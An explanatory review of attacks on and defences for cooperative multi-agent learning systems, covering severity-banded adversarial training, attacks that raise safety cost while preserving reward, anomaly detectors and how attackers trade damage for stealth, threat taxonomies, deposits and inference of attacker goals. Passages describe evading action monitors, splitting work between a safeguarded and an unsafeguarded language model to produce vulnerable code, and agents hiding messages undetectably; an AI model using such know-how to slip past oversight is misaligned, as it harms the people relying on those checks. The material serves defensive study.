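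severity = (Vmax − V) / (Vmax − Vmin).

In the crate example, the reference policy is to carry crates, with Vmax = 100 and Vmin = 0. A partner that skips 30% of its jobs leaves the team with 70, so its severity is 0.3.

The method, BATPAL, divides the severity scale from 0 to 1 into K equal bands and trains one adversary for each. Each adversary tries to do as much damage as possible to the team being trained, but its severity against the reference team must stay within its band. Training must therefore measure every adversary against both teams. A penalty that grows steeply near the edges of a band keeps the adversary inside it.

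The new team faces these adversaries in random order, mixed with episodes that have no adversary. A neural network learns to estimate which member is compromised and which band the attacker belongs to, and the team's policy uses this estimate. With five bands, the choices in the crate example are as follows.

| Band | Jobs the partner skips | Lowest value of carrying crates | Value of moving boxes | Better choice for the band |
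|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | 80 | 40 | Crates |
| 2 | 20–40% | 60 | 40 | Crates |
| 3 | 40–60% | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 4 | 60–80% | 20 | 40 | Boxes |
| 5 | 80–100% | 0 | 40 | Boxes |

A robot that recognises the band carries crates when its partner skips one job in ten, and avoids the loss from overcaution.

Kazari and Dán prove that a team prepared for the worst attacker in band k has a regret of at most

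k(Vmax − Vmin)/K

against any attacker in that band. With Vmax = 100, Vmin = 0 and K = 5, the limit is 20 in the lowest band and 100 in the highest. With a single band, which amounts to ordinary worst-case training, the limit is 100 for every attacker.

The reference team earns at least 80 against every attacker in the lowest band, so the policy with the best guarantee for that band also earns at least 80 against each of them. No policy can earn more than 100 against any opponent, so the policy with the best guarantee earns at most 20 less than any other policy would against the same attacker.

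By the same reasoning, the reference team, which has no defence, also has a regret of at most 20 in the lowest band. The bound therefore shows that preparing for mild attackers separately avoids the worst overcaution, but not that it improves on doing nothing. The bound also assumes that the team knows the band and that every agent sees the full state of the environment. Experiments are needed to test whether the method helps a team that has to guess the band.

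### How well the graded training worked

Kazari and Dán used four bands and tested BATPAL in four main environments. In Foraging, five agents collect food together, and in Spread, three agents must cover separate places. The other two are StarCraft battles, one with a team of five agents and one with a team of ten. The comparison methods included Li and colleagues' method and Gen-Maxmin, whose training adversary attacks on half of its steps and cooperates on the rest. An "informed" defender, which knew the attacker's type and had trained against it, shows roughly how well a team could have done.

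The tests used ten attacks, but four came from BATPAL's training and three from the training of the other methods. The next table averages results over the three that no method was trained on. The StarCraft figures are percentages of games won, and the others are rewards on the 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by 100.

| Environment | BATPAL | Li and colleagues | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Ordinary training | Informed defender |
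|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 49 | 24 | 39 | 23 | 28 | 58 |
| Spread | 73 | 49 | 60 | 13 | 58 | 78 |
| StarCraft, five agents | 65 | 39 | 30 | 38 | 16 | 83 |
| StarCraft, ten agents | 88 | 72 | 78 | 80 | 45 | 91 |

Excluding the informed defender, BATPAL did best in all four environments. It also did at least as well as ordinary training when nobody attacked, so it didn't lose performance through overcaution. In Foraging and Spread, two of the three older robust methods did worse under attack than a team with no defence.

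The results are less even for individual attacks. In the smaller StarCraft battle, BATPAL won 66% of games against the mildest of its own training adversaries, compared with 84% for Gen-Maxmin and 96% for the informed defender. This is a notable weakness because mild attackers were the main reason for using bands. Kazari and Dán describe the performance as almost free of regret against various unseen attacks. That description fits the larger battle, where BATPAL averaged 3 points behind the informed defender, better than the smaller one, where it averaged 18 points behind.

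Kazari and Dán also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Against an unseen attacker that simply minimised reward in the smaller battle, the full method won 72% of games. Without the belief about who was compromised, it won 33%. Supplying the true type instead of an estimate gave 34%, which they attribute to a severity band not identifying the particular attack. Training with three bands instead of four lowered the win rate to 16%, although the number of bands made less difference in the other environments.

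Attacks that capture several members are harder to resist. In the larger battle, a version of BATPAL trained for three captured members won 32% of games against the most damaging attack when two members were captured, but none when three were. The other two methods in this test also won no games with three members captured.

All ten attacks reduce the team's reward, although two are also designed to look normal. Kazari and Dán designed the method for attackers with unknown objectives, but did not test it on an attacker whose objective was unrelated to the team's reward.

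### An attacker with a severity of zero

Suppose the robot's partner carries its share of every crate and records the layout of the warehouse for a rival company. The team still earns 100, so the partner's severity is

(100 − 100) / (100 − 0) = 0.

The lowest band starts just above zero, so this attacker falls outside every band. It has the same severity as a good teammate. This follows from the definition, and Kazari and Dán did not test such an attacker in an experiment.

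Adding more bands wouldn't help, because they would only divide the same scale more finely. A more accurate estimate of severity wouldn't help either, because the correct estimate is zero. The team's regret is also zero, because it couldn't earn more reward by treating the partner differently. The method meets its design goal, which concerns only reward.

An attacker can also have a severity of zero and still behave unusually. Suppose two routes through the warehouse are equally fast, and honest partners use both. The spy always takes the one that passes the safe. The team loses nothing, but someone who kept a record of the partner's routes might notice the pattern.

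An attacker with a target policy can benefit from the defence. Suppose the attacker sells a crate-moving service and wants the robot to stop carrying crates, so the attacker makes the robot's partner skip 70% of its jobs. Carrying crates is now worth 30 and carrying boxes is worth 40. A well-trained robot correctly switches to boxes, which raises the team's reward but also gives the attacker what it wanted.

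### Raising danger while reward stays normal

Some designers give a team a safety cost as well as a reward. The cost counts dangerous events or conditions, and the agents learn to earn as much reward as they can while keeping the cost below a limit. An attacker may want to raise this cost without lowering the reward.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an attack of this kind. After training has finished, the attacker makes small changes to what some agents observe. It tries to maximize the safety cost while keeping average reward at least as high as normal.

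At each step, the attacker first chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents. The honest agents may partly compensate for a teammate's dangerous move. If a car swerves towards its neighbour, for example, the neighbour may move away. The attacker therefore looks for actions that remain dangerous even after the honest agents' best response within a limited range. It then searches for small changes to the observations that will make the compromised agents choose those actions.

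Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four safe-learning algorithms. In one test, six agents controlled a simulated robot hand, and the attacker altered the observations of two of them.

| Training algorithm | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal safety cost | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 544.8 | 66.1 | 126.4 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 634.7 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
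| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 635.7 | 7.2 | 18.8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 548.0 | 26.9 | 43.1 |

The safety cost rose for all four teams and nearly doubled for the first, while every team's average reward rose slightly. Results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 41 for the first team's cost under attack. An older attack designed for single agents raised that team's cost to 119.3, so the evidence that safety is vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that the new attack is much better than the older one.

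Reward can rise because the safety limit normally keeps the agents from taking riskier actions that earn more. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that chose actions with a high predicted reward instead of a high predicted cost, and it still raised the first team's safety cost from 66.1 to 107.7. An attacker can therefore make a team more dangerous by pushing it to seek more reward.

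A monitor that raises an alarm only when average reward falls would miss these attacks. If Vmax were the normal reward of a safety-limited team, the severity formula would even give a value slightly below zero. The formula assumes that no behaviour earns more than the reference team, which isn't true of a team that gives up reward for safety.

One remedy is to monitor a combined score, reward − w × safety cost, where w is the amount of reward that one unit of safety is worth. For the first team, the attack changes this score by

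18.5 − 60.3w.

The score falls only if w is above about 0.31, so a designer who gives safety too little weight would still see an improvement. Tracking safety and task performance separately avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring both, and suggest comparing a team's predicted safety cost with its actual cost. They didn't test either defence.

The attacker had full access to the agents' networks, which few outsiders would have. The paper derives an upper limit on the extra cost in a single step, and this limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. The measured growth was much slower. For the first team, the increase was 40 with one compromised agent, 60 with two and 64 with three.

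### Why damaging attacks tend to look unusual

A team can also watch what its members do instead of what it earns. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent learn to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. At every step, it gives a teammate the score

log(predicted probability of the action taken / probability of the likeliest action)

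and averages the scores over recent steps. A low average suggests that someone has taken control of the teammate.

Suppose an agent expects its teammate to go left with probability 0.6, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.1. With natural logarithms, these moves score 0, −0.69 and −1.79. A teammate that behaves as predicted averages −0.39, and one that always goes right averages −1.79.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of attack in four environments. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it rates an attacked run as more abnormal than a normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detector's scores ranged from 0.873 to 1, and seven of the eight were at least 0.96.

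An attacker that always chose the most likely move would score 0, which is higher than normal, so a detector that looks only for low scores would miss it. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) addresses this in a version for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Its detector adds up deviations in both directions, so it also reacts to a teammate that is too predictable. The detector's accuracy was above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in every environment.

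An attacker that knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Kazari and colleagues' first paper models an attacker that maximises

damage to the team's reward + λ × its own normality score,

where a larger λ puts more weight on looking normal. Kazari and Dán later used attackers of this kind. The next table shows how a team with ordinary training did against them, on the same scales as before. Lower figures mean more damage.

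| Environment | Attacker wants only damage | Attacker also wants to look normal | Attacker puts more weight on looking normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 24 | 24 | 35 |
| Spread | 53 | 59 | 63 |
| StarCraft, five agents | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| StarCraft, ten agents | 46 | 47 | 42 |

In three of the four environments, the attacker that gave the most weight to looking normal did the least damage. The larger StarCraft battle was the exception, though the differences there were small.

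Kazari and Dán also give a mathematical reason for this trade-off. Let D measure how far an agent's behaviour under attack differs from its normal behaviour, as the average gain per step in the logarithm of an informed observer's odds. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and all agents can see the full state, then

D ≥ (1 − γ)²/2 × (lost reward)²,

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, a team can earn a total of at most 100. An attack that costs it 50 must have a D of at least 0.125. An observer who knew both the normal and the hostile policy, and started with even odds, would then need roughly 37 steps or fewer to reach odds of 99 to 1. If the attack costs only 10, D may be as low as 0.005, and the observer may need about 900 steps.

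If an attack doesn't reduce the team's reward, the inequality only requires D to be at least zero. The trade-off therefore constrains only attackers that need the team to lose reward. A spy that follows its normal policy and only records what it sees has a D of zero, so no detector that watches its actions can find it, however accurate the detector's predictions are.

The spy that always walks past the safe also doesn't reduce the team's reward, but its D is above zero, so a detector might notice it. The same may be true of attacks on safety, because they change what the compromised agents do. Zhu and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it preserves reward, but they didn't test it against a detector that monitors actions. An attacker steering the team towards a target policy avoids the trade-off if that policy earns as much reward as the team's usual behaviour.

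Even for detectable attacks, a designer has to decide how unusual behaviour must be before it triggers an alarm. *BARD-MARL* (2026) ranks traffic signals by how suspicious they look, in tests where 10%, 20% or 30% of them are compromised. The detector is given the true percentage and flags that share of the signals. With 20 signals and a given percentage of 10%, it would always flag two, even if none were compromised. The paper leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work.

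### Which defences carry over

A defence that limits one attacker's success can have no effect on another's. The table covers four goals. In its last column, "no effect" refers to a spy that behaves exactly like an honest teammate.

| Defence | Goal: low team reward | Goal: a target policy | Goal: unsafe behaviour | Goal: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training, with or without bands | Limits the damage | Limits lost reward, but the attacker may still succeed | Limits lost reward, but not danger | No effect |
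| Monitoring reward | Can reveal the attack | Helps only if the target policy costs reward | Misses attacks that preserve reward | No effect |
| Monitoring safety cost | Helps only if the attack also causes danger | Helps only if the target policy is dangerous | Should reveal the attack, but untested | No effect |
| Detecting unusual actions | Worked well in tests | May help if the attacker has to act unusually | May help, but untested | No effect |

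Worst-case training can protect against unsafe behaviour as well as lost reward if the designers subtract a safety penalty from the reward before training. An adversary that minimises the combined score will then look for unsafe behaviour too. As with the construction firm's later losses, this works only for harms that the designers foresee and can measure. For example, a warehouse operator can count collisions but has no ongoing measure of what a rival has learned about its floor plan.

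Restricting what each agent can see or do gives protection that depends less on the attacker's goal. A partner that never receives the full warehouse map can't pass it on, and one that can't enter the loading bay can't cause a collision there. But an honest partner may need the map to choose a good route, so the restriction can lower the team's reward even when nobody attacks.

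## How should a threat analysis treat the attacker's goal?

A threat analysis often starts from a published list of attack goals. The lists differ in what they count as an attack, so the choice of list affects which attackers an analyst looks for.

### Published lists of goals

Standen and colleagues sort attacks on learning agents by four objectives. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any change in what the agent does. In an action-based attack, the attacker wants the agent to choose a particular action, and in a state-based attack, to end up in a particular situation, such as a place on a map. In a reward-based attack, the attacker wants to raise its own reward or lower the victim's. The survey cites 27 works under reward-based objectives, 15 under untargeted, four under state-based and three under action-based, and a few works appear more than once.

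The four objectives don't include learning a secret because of how Standen and colleagues selected papers. They narrowed about 350 papers to 57, keeping only work on attacks, which they define as reducing the target's performance. This definition would have excluded a study of what an observer can infer from an agent's moves, so the omission doesn't show that attacks aimed at learning secrets are rare.

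An untargeted attack can also succeed in changing an agent's action without doing any harm, since the new action may be as good as the old one. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) separates success from impact in attacks on messages between agents, and proposes training objectives that trade one off against the other.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025) presents the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts goals by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy. In slides on the same subject, Vassilev describes these goals as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, causing incorrect output, and learning about things like the training data.

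The NIST taxonomy covers spies, but a malicious bidder is hard to classify under it. When B raises its losing bid in the second-price auction, A pays more, even though A's software stays available, reveals nothing new and bids what it should.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues group threats to networks of AI agents into ten kinds, mostly by how the attack works. In a swarm attack, for example, many agents combine to overwhelm a target, while a cascade attack spreads from one agent to the next. They note that threats could also be grouped in other ways, for example by the attacker's capability or the part of the system affected. The next table gives the closest category for four kinds of attacker in an ad auction.

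| Bidder | Standen and colleagues | Vassilev | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious bidder | Reward-based | None, if all the software works correctly | Conflict and social dilemmas |
| Steering bidder | Action-based | Integrity | Exploitation |
| Valuation spy | None | Privacy | Privacy and information integrity |
| Bidder with an outside bet | Depends on how it tries to win the bet | Depends on how it tries to win the bet | Depends on how it tries to win the bet |

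The last row has no category of its own because all three lists describe what happens to the system. Someone who has bet on high prices and someone who hates A may do the same thing to the auction.

### From losses to tests

An analyst can instead start from what people have to lose and work towards the attackers who would want to take it:

1. List what each party values, including things that no reward measures.
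2. For each item, ask who would gain if the party lost it.
3. Express each attacker's goal as a quantity that a tester could measure.
4. State what the attacker would have to see, control or pay for.
5. Work out what the defender would observe during the attack.
6. Choose a defence, and check how it affects the other attackers on the list.
7. Train an attacker to maximise its own quantity, and run it against the defended system.

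In the ad auction, A values the slots it wins and the money it keeps, and its software's reward covers both. A also wants to keep its valuations secret and to have its software learn habits that suit A, but the reward covers neither. The seller values its income, and the company that runs the auction values advertisers' trust.

An analyst who asks who would gain from an attack will find the supplier and the website owner from the first section, and may also find less obvious suspects. The seller gains when A pays too much, so it might place false bids itself. Someone who has bet on the cost of advertising could also gain, for instance by holding a contract that pays out if the day's average price is above 8 cents.

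| Bidder | What it maximises | Access it needs | What a defender would see | Defence to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Value of the slots it wins, minus their price | Permission to bid | Bids that follow its own values | The ordinary auction rules |
| Malicious bidder | A's losses | Permission to bid, and a good estimate of A's bids | Losing bids just below A's | Hide A's past bids, or stop losing bids from setting the price |
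| Steering bidder | Share of A's spending that goes to a chosen site | Influence over the results that A's software learns from | Many clicks on that site but few sales | Check clicks, or let the software learn from sales |
| Valuation spy | Accuracy of its guess about A's values | Published results, or permission to bid | Nothing if it only watches, odd bids if it probes | Publish less |
| Bidder with an outside bet | Payout from the bet, plus its payoff in the auction | Enough bids to move the average price, and someone who will take the bet | Higher bids when the contract is close to paying out | Ban such bets, and compare bids with betting records |

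Evidence that a bidder is doing harm may not reveal what kind of attacker it is. Suppose that A's and B's values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 cents. If both bid their values, the losing bid comes within 1 cent of the winning one in 19% of auctions. If B loses five such auctions, all five of its bids would be that close only about once in 4,000 cases. An operator who saw this pattern would have good reason to think B was raising A's price on purpose. But a malicious bidder, a bidder with an outside bet and a friend of the seller would all produce the same pattern.

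The operator might respond by switching to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. B's losing bid would then no longer set the price, although A's software might still learn to bid more after strong competition. But the change helps a spy if the operator publishes prices. With two bidders and the values just described, the equilibrium policy in a first-price auction is to bid half one's value, so a published price of 4 cents shows that the slot was worth 8 cents to the winner. In a second-price auction, the same price shows only that the slot was worth at least 4 cents.

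For the final test, the tester can use an ordinary learning algorithm to train the malicious bidder or the bettor against a frozen copy of A's software, as Gleave and colleagues did to train opponents for simulated robots. To test for leakage, the tester can train a model to guess A's values from the published results and compare its accuracy with that of a guess made without those results.

The steering bidder is harder to train because its victim has to keep learning during the test. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, that could be adapted for this. The shaping agent uses one policy for a whole episode, then observes how the other agent has changed before choosing the next. Over many episodes, it learns which sequence of policies brings the most reward, without access to the other agent's learning rule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where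 each player can cooperate with the other or exploit it, the method got a higher reward than mutual cooperation would have given against every opponent tested.

That shaping agent was a competitor because it maximised its own return. A tester could instead make it maximise the share of A's spending that goes to the chosen site, and should then report that share separately from A's reward.

### Where fees and deposits work

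An operator may be able to deter some attackers by making misbehaviour expensive. Suppose each bidder pays a deposit D, which it loses if the operator proves that it broke a rule. If the operator catches a fraction p of offences and an offence earns the bidder G, the deposit deters a bidder that cares only about money when

p × D > G.

Deposits work well against competitors because the values and prices in the auction limit what a competitor can gain. A bidder that wins a slot worth 6 cents at a price of 8 saves 2 cents by refusing to pay. The operator always notices a missing payment, so p is 1 and any deposit above 2 cents is enough.

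A malicious bidder values its rivals' losses as well as its own money. In the spite formula from the first section, B gives those losses a weight of α, so raising A's price by 3 cents is worth 3α to B, while the expected penalty lowers B's payoff by (1 − α)pD. The deposit deters B only if pD is greater than 3α/(1 − α), which is a third of a cent at α = 0.1, 3 cents at α = 0.5 and 27 cents at α = 0.9. At α = 1, no deposit is large enough. The operator would also have to prove an offence, but high losing bids don't break the rules of an ordinary auction, and B can always claim that the slot was worth 9 cents to it.

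A spy that probes by bidding has to pay for the information. In an earlier example, B's bid of 9 cents revealed A's value and cost B an average of 1 cent. A fee of 2 cents per bid would raise that cost to 3 cents, which might stop a rival with little use for the information but wouldn't stop a supplier who expected to save thousands of dollars in a negotiation. A spy who only reads published results never pays the fee. The fee also does nothing against a steering attacker that uses false clicks, unless the operator can trace the clicks to a bidder.

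Outside bets are especially hard to deter because the bettor can choose how much to stake. A deposit large enough to deter a small bet may not deter a large one. The Ukrainian e-sports player in the first section received an average of 2,244 dollars for each match he threw. If the organisers caught one thrown match in ten and he kept his fee even when caught, the deposit for each match would have had to exceed 22,440 dollars to deter him.

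Honest participants may be unable to afford such deposits, and they also lose money to false accusations. If an attack on one ad slot earns a dollar outside the auction and the operator catches one attack in ten, the deposit has to exceed 10 dollars to deter the attack. If the operator wrongly accuses 1% of honest bids, each honest bid costs an average of 10 cents in lost deposits, which is as much as the slot is worth to A.

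### Limiting powers instead of guessing goals

Cryptographers usually leave the attacker's goal out of the analysis. They state what an attacker can do, such as read certain messages or control a certain number of machines, and then prove that nobody with those powers can break a given protection.

One standard attacker, the honest-but-curious participant, follows the protocol but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to learn from them. A stronger attacker may also break the protocol. Cryptographers call this attacker malicious whatever its motive, so they use the word more broadly than game theorists do.

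A protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious participant if the participant could use only its own input and the final answer to produce a convincing imitation of all the messages it saw. The messages then reveal nothing beyond what the answer reveals.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of hospitals that compute an average recovery time without sharing their own figures. Three hospitals might have figures of 5, 7 and 9 days. Each splits its figure into three random numbers from 0 to 99 whose sum ends in the two digits of that figure. The first hospital might split 5 into 62, 81 and 62, which add up to 205 and so end in 05. Each hospital keeps one number and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the three numbers it has and announces the last two digits of the sum.

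| | Hospital 1 has | Hospital 2 has | Hospital 3 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital 1, for 5 days | 62 | 81 | 62 |
| From hospital 2, for 7 days | 14 | 55 | 38 |
| From hospital 3, for 9 days | 90 | 27 | 92 |
| Announcement | 66 | 63 | 92 |

The announcements add up to 221. The last two digits give the total, 21 days, so the average is 7. Hospital 1 can subtract its own 5 from the total and conclude that the other two figures add up to 16, but it can't work out either one. No protocol could hide the 16 from hospital 1, because it follows from the answer and hospital 1's own figure.

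The honest-but-curious model suits attackers that want information. The spy in the previous section fits this model because it did its share of the work while recording the warehouse's layout. A defender who uses the model doesn't have to guess who would buy the layout.

Bidders could run a second-price auction through a protocol of this kind, so that the auctioneer learned only the winner and the price. An employee of the auctioneer could then no longer sell the full list of bids. But B could still probe A's value with its own bid, because the protocol has to accept any bid. The protocol also would not stop the malicious bidder, the steering bidder or the bettor, who can all use ordinary bids.

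Learning agents reveal information through their actions, and encryption can't hide a robot's route from another robot in the same room. Many agents also communicate in ordinary language instead of fixed message formats, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that such systems fall outside the threat models that cryptographers normally use.

An agent's capabilities are also hard to bound if it can use other agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable language model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that lacked them. Alone, each model produced the intended vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts. When the researchers divided the work between the models, the pair succeeded in 43%. An analyst who had tested each model separately would have badly underestimated an attacker who had both.

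Agents may hide messages in ordinary text so well that no statistical test can find them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit the harm undetectable communication can do.

### Putting probabilities on goals

Adversarial risk analysis, unlike cryptography, models the attacker's goal explicitly. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker might want, know and be able to do, and works out the attacker's best action in each case. This gives a probability for each attack, and the defender then chooses the response with the best expected result.

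Suppose advertiser A can afford only one protection. It estimates a 20% chance that someone is steering its software, which would cost it $50 a day, and a 5% chance that someone is collecting its valuations, which would cost it $400 a day. The expected losses are $10 and $20 a day. If each protection would prevent the whole loss, A should protect its valuations. If the chance that someone is collecting them were below 2.5%, A should protect against steering instead. A planner who looked only at the worst case would protect the valuations however small that chance was.

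Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, apply this approach to a learning agent with one opponent. The agent estimates the value of each of its actions a in a situation s by averaging over the opponent's possible moves b:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b | s) × Q(s, a, b),

where p(b | s) is the probability that the agent assigns to move b.

The simplest version of the agent estimates these probabilities by counting the opponent's moves. If it starts with a count of one for each of two moves and then sees the first move three times in a row, it expects that move next with probability 4/5. A more sophisticated version assumes the opponent is also counting, and uses the opponent's rewards to work out its best reply.

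In the repeated game of chicken, where both players do badly if neither gives way, an opponent with an adaptive learning rule exploited the simple version, but the sophisticated version did better than that opponent. In another test, the agent chose between two boxes, and an adversary put the reward in the box it expected the agent not to choose. Gallego and colleagues report that an agent with a model of the adversary achieved the best possible results, while standard learning methods failed.

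However, the sophisticated version has to observe the opponent's reward after every round, and a defender can't normally see the payout from an outside bet or what a spy is paid for a secret. The counting version doesn't need to see rewards, but it assigns probabilities to moves, not goals. It might predict that B will bid 9 cents tomorrow without showing whether B is malicious or has placed an outside bet. If a spy only watches, the counting version has no moves to count.

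Researchers have used a related approach at Los Angeles International Airport, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The system, called ARMOR, is based on a game in which the defender commits to a random plan and the attacker responds as well as it can. Bayesian versions of such games allow several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. Such a model is easier to justify for an airport, where the possible targets are known, than for a new market of learning agents, where nobody has records of past attacks to estimate the probabilities from.

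Attackers may also change their behaviour in response to the defence. If people learned that A protected only its valuations, more of them might try to steer its software, which would make the original estimate of 20% too low. An analyst can set aside some probability for goals that nobody has thought of, but can't calculate what an attacker with an unknown goal would do. Probabilities therefore help a defender decide which listed goals to deal with first, but the defender still needs the list.

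### Inferring the goal from an attack

After an attack, a defender may be able to infer the attacker's goal from what the attacker did. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) considers a defender that observes how an attacker has altered the inputs to a prediction model. The method searches for values of the attacker's knowledge of the model, capability to change inputs, and objective that would make the observed changes its best choice.

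A simplified case shows why several attackers may fit. Suppose that a model has two inputs, each of which affects a separate output. The attacker changes the inputs by x₁ and x₂ to maximise

w₁(m₁x₁)² + w₂(m₂x₂)²,

subject to c₁x₁² + c₂x₂² ≤ 1. Here w is how much the attacker cares about an output, m is how strongly it believes the input affects that output, and c is how costly the input is to change. Its best attack changes only the input with the larger value of wm²/c.

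| Attacker | w₁, w₂ | m₁, m₂ | c₁, c₂ | wm²/c for each input | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more about the first output | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | Change the first input by 1 |
| Believes the first output is more sensitive | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | Change the first input by 1 |
| Finds the second input harder to change | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1 and 0.25 | Change the first input by 1 |

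The three attackers differ in objective, knowledge and capability respectively, but they make the same attack. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any attack on a linear model and any fixed choice of two of these characteristics, some value of the third makes the attack optimal. Seeing more attacks may not help tell the attackers apart, because the best attack on a linear model is often the same for every input.

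Polynomial models respond to the same change differently at different inputs, so each attack can add information. Choi and colleagues scored their estimates on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing the true value, 0 is no better than the defender's starting assumption, and negative scores are worse than that assumption. The next table gives their results on artificial data.

| Model | Capability | Objective | Knowledge |
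|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Linear, 16 inputs | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial, 2 inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
| Polynomial, 16 inputs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

The inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly in all four cases, even where the estimates were poor. The capability scores for linear models are also generous, because the defender received extra information about the attacker's limits. Knowledge remained hard to infer from polynomial models. With 12 inputs, increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 1,000 raised the knowledge score only from 0.46–0.48 to 0.49–0.50, and increasing them to 5,000 did not raise it further.

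A wrong explanation can still be useful for defence. In the simplified case, a defender can block all three attackers without knowing which one it faces by making the model resistant to changes in the first input. Choi and colleagues tested this on real data by training models to resist the inferred attacker and comparing the improvement with that from knowing the true attacker. On one set of handwritten digits, the linear model's defender learned almost nothing about what the attacker knew, but still obtained 95–97% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have given.

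In Choi and colleagues' summary, the defender achieved roughly 90–100% of the possible improvement. When the defender had to infer the attacker's objective, the range was 72–105%. A comparison defender that had the same background information but saw no attacks achieved only 15–20%, so seeing the attacks helped. But the possible improvement was small. In the tests on objectives, even perfect information about the attacker raised measured performance by only 0.02–0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

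The defender's inference about the attacker may also lead to wrong predictions once the defence changes the attacker's options. Suppose the defender in the simplified case reduces the first output's sensitivity to 0.7, leaves the second at 1, and all three attackers learn the true sensitivities. The attacker that cares more about the first output still attacks the first input, since 4 × 0.7² = 1.96 is greater than 1, and so does the one that finds the second input harder to change. But the attacker that had overestimated the first output's sensitivity switches to the second input, because 0.7² = 0.49 is less than 1. A defender that had attributed this attacker's earlier choice to either of the other two explanations would not expect the switch.

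These experiments used fairly simple prediction models, not agents that learn from one another. The defender also had to know the original inputs, the altered inputs and the general form of the attacker's objective. In an auction, an operator sees B's bid of 9 cents but doesn't know what B would have bid honestly. A spy that only reads published results alters nothing, so the defender has no altered inputs from which to infer its goal.
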